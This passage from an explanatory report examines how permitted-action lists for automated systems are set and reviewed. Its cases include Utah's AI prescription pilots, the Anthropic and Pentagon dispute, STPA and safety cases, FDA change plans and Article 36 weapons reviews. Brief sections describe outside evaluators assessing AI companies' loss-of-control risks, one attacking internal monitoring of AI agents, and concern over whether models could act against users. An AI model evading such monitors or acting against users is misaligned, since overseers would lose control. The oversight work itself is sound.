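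Another waiver protects physicians. Each renewal carries a physician's name, and the Division agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber while relying on the AI system, as long as the physician doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the named professionals as responsible for what the tool does and their licensing standards as "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic contract. Patients can still sue, but the licensing authority has agreed not to discipline physicians for being the named prescriber in the very cases where accountability depends most on the named physician.

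#### The physician checks

The contract sets out three phases of review. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision afterwards. After that, they review a monthly sample of 5–10%. The Office later required each group of medicines to reach 250 prescriptions separately before the Office can move it to the second phase.

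The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no thresholds it must meet. Legion Health, which runs a second renewal pilot, does have required agreement rates. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* gives them as more than 98% for the first 250 requests and more than 99% for the next 1,000.

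Doctronic's published results for its first five months would not have met that standard. Fierce Healthcare reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure uses a lenient test, since one approval out of two counts as a success. The physicians also worked with Doctronic, and the sample was small, though the Office has started an independent review.

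When the system passed a case on for clinical reasons instead of renewing the prescription, physicians thought it was right 69% of the time and too cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. Doing so would change what patients receive even if the drug list stayed the same.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefits yet. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to work independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review in such pilots starts out continuous and becomes occasional.

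#### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that a renewal is itself a clinical decision, because someone has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether new medicines interact with it. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on a poor treatment for years. The board also objected to the process and wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before it starts.

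The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Division and the Office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still checking every renewal. They pointed out that the board's role is advisory, and criticised the 11 signatories among its 14 members for acting outside a public meeting. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, summed up the message as "no, you don't have a say in it" in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

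The state had a good answer on immediate safety, since physicians were still approving every renewal, but a weaker one on consultation. Fifteen days later, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that the state's own reviewers had let through. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards, whom the state had not consulted, had helped to find the problem by publicly raising concerns about several medicines on the list. By October, Doctronic's list no longer included flecainide or butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

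The memorandum also considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full medical records, and recommends only encouraging patients to share them. One reason it gives is that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it then proposes that patients taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, should have current laboratory results on file before a renewal, and that patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, should have a blood test. All four drugs were on the list. Either they did not meet the stated criterion for inclusion, or the criterion was too loose to support the Office's argument.

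#### Insurance and growth

Doctronic's contract leaves an injured patient's legal remedies intact and requires the company to cover claims against the two state agencies. But the company's public terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a memorandum, the Office called for removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewal decisions from the cap.

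The company has to arrange the insurance, rather than the state or the patient. The Utah Office of AI Policy's current rules require each participant to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or to self-insure, before it enrols a patient. The Doctronic contract requires adequate financial resources and doesn't mention insurance, but the Office's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires applicants to submit their insurance policy before signing.

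Utah approved three more pilots for the programme in October 2026. Stevens (2026) writes in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that they cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the new systems could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state's published list then had five companies: Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI for renewals, Nolla Health for acne, and Expect Fitness for physical therapy.

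Nolla's system goes beyond renewals and may write a patient's first prescription, Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. To compensate, the state has set a much shorter list of permitted treatments and stricter checks. The system may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or severely affected. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Before Nolla can apply for lighter review, physicians must agree with the system at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and the system must not have missed any case it should have stopped.

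The medical board now also has a working group on AI that meets regularly with the Office and comments on proposals before approval. Its influence may depend on how many proposals its members can read. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, officials asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In Utah, a government limited what a company's system could do. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense argued over whether Anthropic could restrict the department's use of models it had bought access to. Anthropic had held a contract worth up to $200 million with the department since the previous summer. It refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The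 department wanted terms that allowed every lawful use.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the company's case in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can buy scattered records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

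The department replied that it had no plans for either use, but it objected to giving a supplier a veto. Federal law and the department's own policies already restrict surveillance and weapons, and it did not want commanders to depend on a company's approval during an operation. A democratic argument also supports the department's position, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management.

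Both arguments have force, because a developer knows more about how its model fails and a military knows more about where it will use the model. But "every lawful use" is a very broad permission. Its scope depends on how the department's lawyers read the law, and it can widen when the law changes, even if nobody edits the contract. States have a separate duty to review the legality of new weapons, but that would not cover surveillance.

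The department's power as a customer soon became part of the dispute. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI, a competitor, reached an agreement with the department that night. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but said it had kept limits similar to Anthropic's, partly by retaining control of the safety software around its models. A supplier that controls such software can still block an action that the contract does not clearly forbid.

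Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case. So the department could keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but other agencies could still use the company's models. Both rulings concerned the penalties, and neither court decided whether the seller or the buyer should set the limits.

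## How can the list be checked before and after release?

Whether the seller or the buyer writes the list, someone else can check it before release and each time it changes. Armed forces have separate legal reviews for weapons. Civilian engineers mostly use hazard analysis, a search for ways that permitted actions could cause harm, and safety cases, which set out the reasons for believing a system is safe enough. Medical regulators also agree on some changes with manufacturers in advance.

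### Asking how each entry could cause harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis that focuses on commands. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what can give commands and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether a hazard could result from not giving it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Finally, they look for reasons the system might behave in each of those ways.

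The method suits software because software can cause an accident while working as its designers intended. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer disables a thruster in mid-air because it has falsely detected a landing. No part has broken, so a search for broken parts would miss the problem.

For the delivery robot, the loss to prevent is an injury to anyone on the road or pavement. The robot's control structure runs from the driving model through the enforcement layer to the wheels, and back through the cameras. The teaching slides of Thomas (2020) also include human operators and their managers, so the people who can edit the list belong in the diagram too. The four questions about "cross at an unsignalled crossing" might produce these answers:

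| Question | How harm could happen | Limit that follows |
|---|---|---|
| What if the robot doesn't cross? | It waits on a narrow pavement, and a wheelchair user goes into the road to get past | Wait only where 1.5 metres of pavement stay free, and call the operator after two minutes |
| What if it crosses? | A motorcycle 60 metres away is travelling at 60 km/h | Set off only if no vehicle could arrive within 6.2 seconds |
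| What if it crosses at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | It checks the road, waits three seconds for a pedestrian to pass and then sets off | Set off within half a second of the check, or check again |
| What if it stops too soon or continues too long? | It stops in a traffic lane, or finds a parked car blocking the far kerb | Check that the far kerb is clear first, and don't let an approaching vehicle cancel a crossing already under way |

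The 6.2 seconds include the 4.2 seconds the robot needs to cross a seven-metre road and a two-second margin. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers 103 metres in that time, more than double the original 50-metre limit. The third row matters because a car that is 50 metres away at the check and travelling at 30 km/h comes 25 metres closer while the robot waits, which leaves it three seconds from the crossing.

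The last row shows a fault that is hard to see in the original entry. Suppose a car doing 30 km/h is 60 metres away when the robot starts to cross. The robot would reach the far kerb three seconds before the car arrived. But the car comes within 50 metres after 1.2 seconds, and an enforcement layer that checks the limit continuously would then block the crossing. The robot would stop two metres into the road, in a traffic lane, because the layer had enforced the list correctly.

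The final step of STPA is to look for reasons why the robot might set off when a vehicle is coming. One reason is a parked van that hides the vehicle from the camera. The entry requires that there be no vehicle nearby, but the layer can only check whether the camera has detected one. The list therefore needs another condition, a clear view for 103 metres in both directions, which would rule out many crossings and increase calls to the operator. STPA doesn't determine whether that is worth it, or what vehicle speed to assume. The 103 metres is based on 60 km/h. At 80 km/h, a motorcycle starting 103 metres away would arrive less than half a second after the robot had cleared the road.

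Analysts can derive operating conditions from hazards in a similar way. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for an automated parking system. It starts from a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, traces the events that could lead to it, and attaches measurable conditions to each event, such as light, visibility and speed. A learning program then adjusts the limits on these conditions using records of simulated drives.

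The adjusted limits show why a person should still read the result. One pair of rules covers driving faster than 56.64 km/h in heavy rain. If the fog figures are visibility in metres, as the paper's units suggest, the rules permit this when visibility is 2,615 metres or less and forbid it when visibility is better. This pattern may be an accident of the simulated data, but an enforcement layer would still apply the rules.

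Some experimental evidence suggests that STPA finds more than older methods. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students analysed three safety-critical systems using STPA and two alternatives. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from each way that a part could fail. On average, STPA users were 12% more effective than FMEA users and 21% more effective than fault tree users, but took 22 and 28 minutes longer respectively. The extra time could explain part of the advantage, and students working on small examples may not resemble professionals working on a whole vehicle.

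A harder problem is that nobody has a complete list of the hazards to compare the results with. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes analysts identified with the hazards people reported over a system's lifetime. That would be a good test, but it would come too late to protect the first people who met the robot.

### Arguing that the system is safe enough

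A safety case assembles the results into a claim, an argument and evidence that a reviewer can judge. The claim might be that the robot is acceptably safe at unsignalled crossings in its mapped district. The argument could be that the camera detects approaching vehicles in time, that the robot always clears the road within 4.2 seconds, and that the enforcement layer blocks every crossing that breaks the limits. Each of these statements needs its own evidence.

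The manufacturer might test the camera on 3,000 approaching vehicles and find that it misses none. If the tests are independent and typical of real traffic, this result supports a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because a camera that missed 1 in 1,000 vehicles would detect all 3,000 only about 5% of the time.

A reviewer could ask whether the tests took place in daylight or included enough motorcycles. Even if the tests were perfect, the conclusion might not follow, because a camera that sees a vehicle may still misjudge its speed. The reviewer can also challenge the word "acceptably". If 100 robots each meet 50 approaching vehicles a day at these crossings, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 means five misses a day. Most misses wouldn't cause a collision, but a city might reasonably refuse to accept five a day.

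Outside reviewers have begun to do this with AI companies' risk reports, which are less formal than a full safety case. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. The review doesn't show that outside review made anyone safer, since the models were probably low-risk anyway.

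The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them look for support and neglect evidence against the claim. Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to believe it. She prefers methods that ask analysts to show how the system could be unsafe. She has an interest in one such method, STPA, because she developed it, but an official inquiry had already described a serious example of this problem.

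In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod that left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have revealed the dangerous design faults. People had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

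Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers. Other defenders of safety cases require authors to record "defeaters", specific reasons why the argument might be wrong, and to answer each one. For the robot, one defeater might be that the test drivers knew about it and slowed down. Recording defeaters improves the document, but an author who never thought of floodwater will not write a defeater about it, so someone else has to look for what the author missed. OpenAI gives a similar reason for using outside testers, whom it describes as additional protection against "self-confirmation".

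### Agreeing changes in advance

A safety case describes one version of a system, but the system's list of permitted actions can change the day after a reviewer approves it. For example, a late change to the flight-control software of Boeing's 737 MAX did not receive full regulatory review. But repeating the full review for every change would be slow and might discourage a manufacturer from correcting faults.

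The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and includes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update, with the scores each new version must reach. The manufacturer must also assess the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination.

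The manufacturer proposes which changes the plan should allow. If the FDA authorises the device with that plan, the manufacturer may make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, it could retrain software that flags suspicious skin marks, or extend it to new cameras that meet a stated image quality. It couldn't use the plan to release a version that fails the agreed tests. It also couldn't use the plan to turn a tool that assists dermatologists into one that diagnoses patients without them, because that would change the device's intended use.

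The plan is in effect a permitted-action list for the manufacturer, and it can have the same weaknesses as a robot's list. Suppose a plan lets each update lower the detection rate by one percentage point in exchange for fewer false alarms. Ten updates could then reduce the rate from 95% to 85%. Comparing every update with the original device would prevent this.

A city safety board could use a similar plan for the robot. The manufacturer might be free to lower speeds, add streets that meet the existing limits, and retrain the camera software if the retrained version passes 3,000 test approaches. Each retrained version would need new test recordings, because developers who reuse the old ones may produce software that does well only on those. Shortening the 6.2-second gap would need the board's approval, just as adding a drug to Doctronic's list needs Utah's.

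Somebody also has to judge when a change has crossed the boundary. Anthropic's safety rules include an early warning threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A developer that decides for itself when a threshold applies can postpone a review without breaking any written rule.

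### What makes a reviewer independent?

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains that the engineering standard IEEE 1012 calls for three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the reviewer forms its own view of the problem. Managerial independence means that the developer doesn't choose what the reviewer examines, and financial independence means that the developer doesn't control the reviewer's budget. These conditions help, but they don't guarantee a good review. In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ, a separate company, served as independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that it had approved BAE Systems' work without reading the reports.

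A careful reviewer can also share the author's blind spots. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the author makes a mistake about situation *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over all situations, the chance that a mistake gets past both people is

E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

where E means the average, and the covariance, Cov, is positive if the same situations are difficult for both people. Suppose each has an average error rate of 10%. If their errors are unrelated, 1% of situations end with an undetected mistake. If both are perfect in half the situations and wrong 20% of the time in the other half, the figure doubles to 2%.

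In an experiment that Ghanem describes, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. AI could make this problem worse. If a manufacturer drafts its list with a language model, and a reviewer uses the same model to look for hazards, both might overlook floodwater even if the two firms have no financial connection. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this effect across models that build, defend and test the same software.

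Checking against the same document can hide mistakes too. A tester who asks only whether the robot obeys its 50-metre limit will pass it even if the limit is wrong, so the reviewer needs the authority to question the limit itself.

#### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two AI companies let outside assessors work inside their offices. The assessors mostly study the companies' models and monitoring rather than the permitted actions of a particular product. Still, the terms they work under are useful evidence of how much independence a developer will accept.

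Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for METR and stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR staff received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

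A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

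| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Four months for six people, within an agreed scope |
| What the company can keep out of the public report | Non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
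| What the assessor may disclose about this | Whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm something |

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce accepts no payment and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will receive the unredacted findings so, unlike the public, it can use them to question the company.

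METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report from inside Anthropic, could give its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written two weeks earlier, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing from it, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. METR's conclusions were better informed because it had wider access, but the redactions made them harder for outsiders to check.

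A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), writing for the company on 4 December, refused to give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee therefore had to judge Anthropic's answer without most of the best evidence.

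The assessors also depend on the companies for continued access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free use of their models, which its staff also use for other research and engineering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any of the four companies in an earlier pilot could leave without the public finding out, and that METR's need for good working relationships affected which redactions it challenged. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its assessment.

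*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic, partly because METR's staff have social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its regulator. But a reviewer without legal powers can still find faults. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for AI agents, and METR reports that this uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

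Access alone may not let an auditor answer the most important questions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's concern that the limits may prevent it from determining whether OpenAI's models could act against users. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly verify or disprove. A permitted-action list is easier to audit in this respect because a reviewer can test a claim like "No vehicle could arrive within 6.2 seconds" on a road, unlike a claim that a model has good intentions.

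### The record, and the people at risk

If the robot hit a motorcyclist two years after release, the investigator would want to know which versions of the list and model were running, what the camera detected, what the model proposed and whether the enforcement layer changed it. That evidence could show that the robot followed its 50-metre limit, but not why anyone chose that distance.

The manufacturer needs a record made at the time of the decision. It should name the people who proposed and approved the entry, and give the alternatives they considered and their reasons for rejecting them. It should also include the assumption that drivers obey the speed limit, any failed tests, and any objections with the replies. If someone later raises the limit or transfers the right to edit it, the record should show who did so. The people who wrote the record should not be able to change it afterwards.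 A forum could then judge each person for their own part, as Bovens prefers.

Detailed records might make staff more cautious about what they write, especially if a court could read it, but memories and conversations are poor substitutes. Apollo's terms, for example, let it publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

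Real conditions can also contradict the original reasons. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 written requirements for a robotic arm that captures space debris. Software monitors detected faults that the researchers introduced deliberately. Some requirements that appeared to be met in simulation ran into the limits of physical hardware. An investigator who has the original test records can tell whether the manufacturer tested the wrong thing or ignored a warning.

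People exposed to the risk usually have little say in any of this. The pedestrians in the robot's district didn't choose the 50-metre limit, and most would learn about it only after an accident. The first step of STPA, deciding which losses matter, is a practical place to involve them. A wheelchair user might mention robots blocking narrow pavements, which an engineer concentrating on collisions could miss. In Utah, outside comments helped to find a risky drug that the state's reviewers had allowed.

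Developers can consult these people early. Farrell and colleagues also describe DAISY, a prototype system that helps hospital staff assess emergency patients. Its developers worked with clinicians and patients from a hospital trust in Yorkshire, and the software applies rules that clinicians specified. Developers who consult people in this way can still ignore what they hear. The robot's neighbours would have more influence if the city safety board could not approve an entry until the manufacturer had answered their objections in writing.

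## How do armed forces review what a weapon may do by itself?

The law requires a state that wants a weapon to examine it before using it, but nobody consults the people the weapon might hit. The main rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States has not, but it has reviewed the legality of new weapons under its own policy since 1974.

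### Legal reviews under Article 36

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must review whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, published a guide to these reviews in 2006. Under the guide, a weapon is new if it is new to that state, so a government that buys a missile its ally has used for years still needs its own review. A state also needs another review if a modification changes how a weapon functions.

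Under the guide, reviewers first check whether a treaty or customary rule bans this particular kind of weapon, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers. If not, they apply the general rules. These prohibit weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that soldiers cannot aim at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit, and weapons likely to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. For a weapon that no existing rule covers, the guide adds a test of humanity and public conscience, although states disagree about whether a weapon can be unlawful on that ground alone.

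Reviewers judge the weapon by its expected use. They don't have to consider every possible misuse, since a soldier can use almost any weapon against civilians. They can also approve a weapon with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

Each state decides who does this work. Sweden has a standing delegation that includes lawyers, doctors and weapons experts. In the United States, lawyers in each military service review the weapons it wants to buy. The treaty sets no procedure and doesn't require a state to publish its conclusions or even confirm that a review took place. Researchers usually estimate that no more than about 20 states review weapons regularly. In Bovens's terms, reviewers often have no forum to answer to outside the ministry that employs them.

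### Why autonomy makes the review harder

A lawyer can review a rifle without knowing where soldiers will use it, because a person will choose each target. With an autonomous weapon, part of that choice is already built into the software, and whether it is lawful depends on where and how long the weapon operates.

Take an invented drone that searches an area and attacks whatever its software classifies as a tank. The software recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. If the drone carries enough missiles to attack everything it selects, the expected results are:

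| Mission | Tanks present | Civilian vehicles present | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert, one hour | 50 | 10 | 47.5 | 0.1 |
| Edge of a town, one hour | 2 | 500 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Edge of a town, four hours, with 500 new civilian vehicles each hour | 2 | 2,000 | 1.9 | 20 |

The drone's permitted action is "attack tanks" on all three missions. In the desert almost every attack hits a tank, but at the edge of the town 72% of the attacks in the first hour hit civilian vehicles. A reviewer couldn't reasonably call the drone indiscriminate by nature, since it works well in the desert, so the approval would have to specify the operating conditions, including the terrain, the expected traffic and the length of the search.

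A software update can then make the reviewer's findings out of date. Suppose an update raises the recognition rate from 95% to 98%, but also raises the share of civilian vehicles that the software mistakes for tanks from 1% to 3%. The drone would now attack 15 civilian vehicles in its first hour near the town, even though its airframe and missiles haven't changed. Article 36 doesn't specify how large a software change has to be before the weapon needs a new review. If the software keeps learning after release, the drone may never fly with the version that was reviewed.

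The lawyer also depends on engineers for the 1% figure. If they measured it in a desert with few tractors, it may be much too low for farmland. A lawyer without technical help may not know to ask where they measured it.

### The US approval process

The United States adds a policy review to the legal one. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the policy in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and clarified the procedure, but set no major new limits on what the military could develop.

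Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The invented drone is therefore autonomous even if an officer typed in the model of tank it should hunt.

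US policy doesn't require a human to approve every attack, though people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version still requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its glossary doesn't define "appropriate".

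An autonomous weapon that needs senior approval must get it twice:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations show that trained people can exercise it with this weapon |
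| Limits and changes | The weapon will keep to the time and area that its commander intends, or else stop or ask for instructions | Monitoring is in place to detect changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Testing | The developers have a plan for realistic tests | The tests cover realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct its behaviour |
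| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

This process handles software changes better than Article 36 does. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. But somebody has to decide which differences are substantial. A working group of officials advises a military service when asked, so a service that considers its update minor might never ask. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about who decides when a weapon needs a review.

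Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior approval. Neither do autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they select equipment, not people, as targets. Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are exempt under the same conditions. The last exemption is for non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which could include jamming a drone's radio. All exempt weapons still need a legal review and testing. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or mines.

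The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover legal reviews, which the directive requires separately.

The approvers and the working group's members are all employed by the government that wants the weapon. They lack the managerial and financial independence that engineers expect of a reviewer under IEEE 1012, although the department does have its own testing office to challenge weak evidence. Outsiders can't tell how well any of this works. No weapon was known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019, according to a congressional research report cited by Human Rights Watch, which also says that an official refused to discuss individual weapons at a briefing in January 2023. That autumn, the department still wouldn't say which weapons it had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet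 on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Developers may have avoided weapons that needed approval, or the reviews may have been secret, and the public record fits either explanation.

### What designers fix and what commanders choose

Even an approved weapon needs further limits for each mission. For the invented drone, the designers and the commander might divide the decisions like this:

| Limit | Designers fix before delivery | The commander chooses for a mission |
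|---|---|---|
| Target | Which shapes and heat patterns count as a tank | Whether to switch on "attack tanks" |
| Certainty | How closely an object must match before the drone attacks | Nothing |
| Area | The largest area the drone can search | Today's search area |
| Time | The longest possible flight | When the search starts and ends |
| Human approval | Whether the drone can attack without asking | Whether to use that mode |

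The second row matters most because the match score determines how many civilian vehicles the drone attacks, but the commander can't change it and may not know what it is. The commander can only compensate by choosing a place with few civilians, and needs an accurate account of how often the software is wrong to do so.

Under the directive, the military services must train operators and commanders to understand a weapon's limits. Senior field commanders must use the weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. They must also get specific approval before attacking with a weapon that was exempt from senior review because it was defensive.

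### The 2026 update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the department to rewrite the directive. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the rewrite was due within 90 days, with yearly reviews afterwards, and that commanders at every level remain personally accountable. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the due date as early September. The update may change any of the 2023 rules.

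Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update to the directive could endanger US troops and their allies. He asked what would protect them if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' human judgement. One of the six questions listed by his office was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. The definitions matter because reclassifying a weapon as semi-autonomous would remove the need for senior approval without making the weapon any safer.

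The memorandum also affects suppliers that want narrower limits. According to Small Wars Journal, it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the department had already decided to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, the issue in its dispute with Anthropic. A supplier that knows its software confuses tractors with tanks can still warn the department, but it has less power to insist on a limit.

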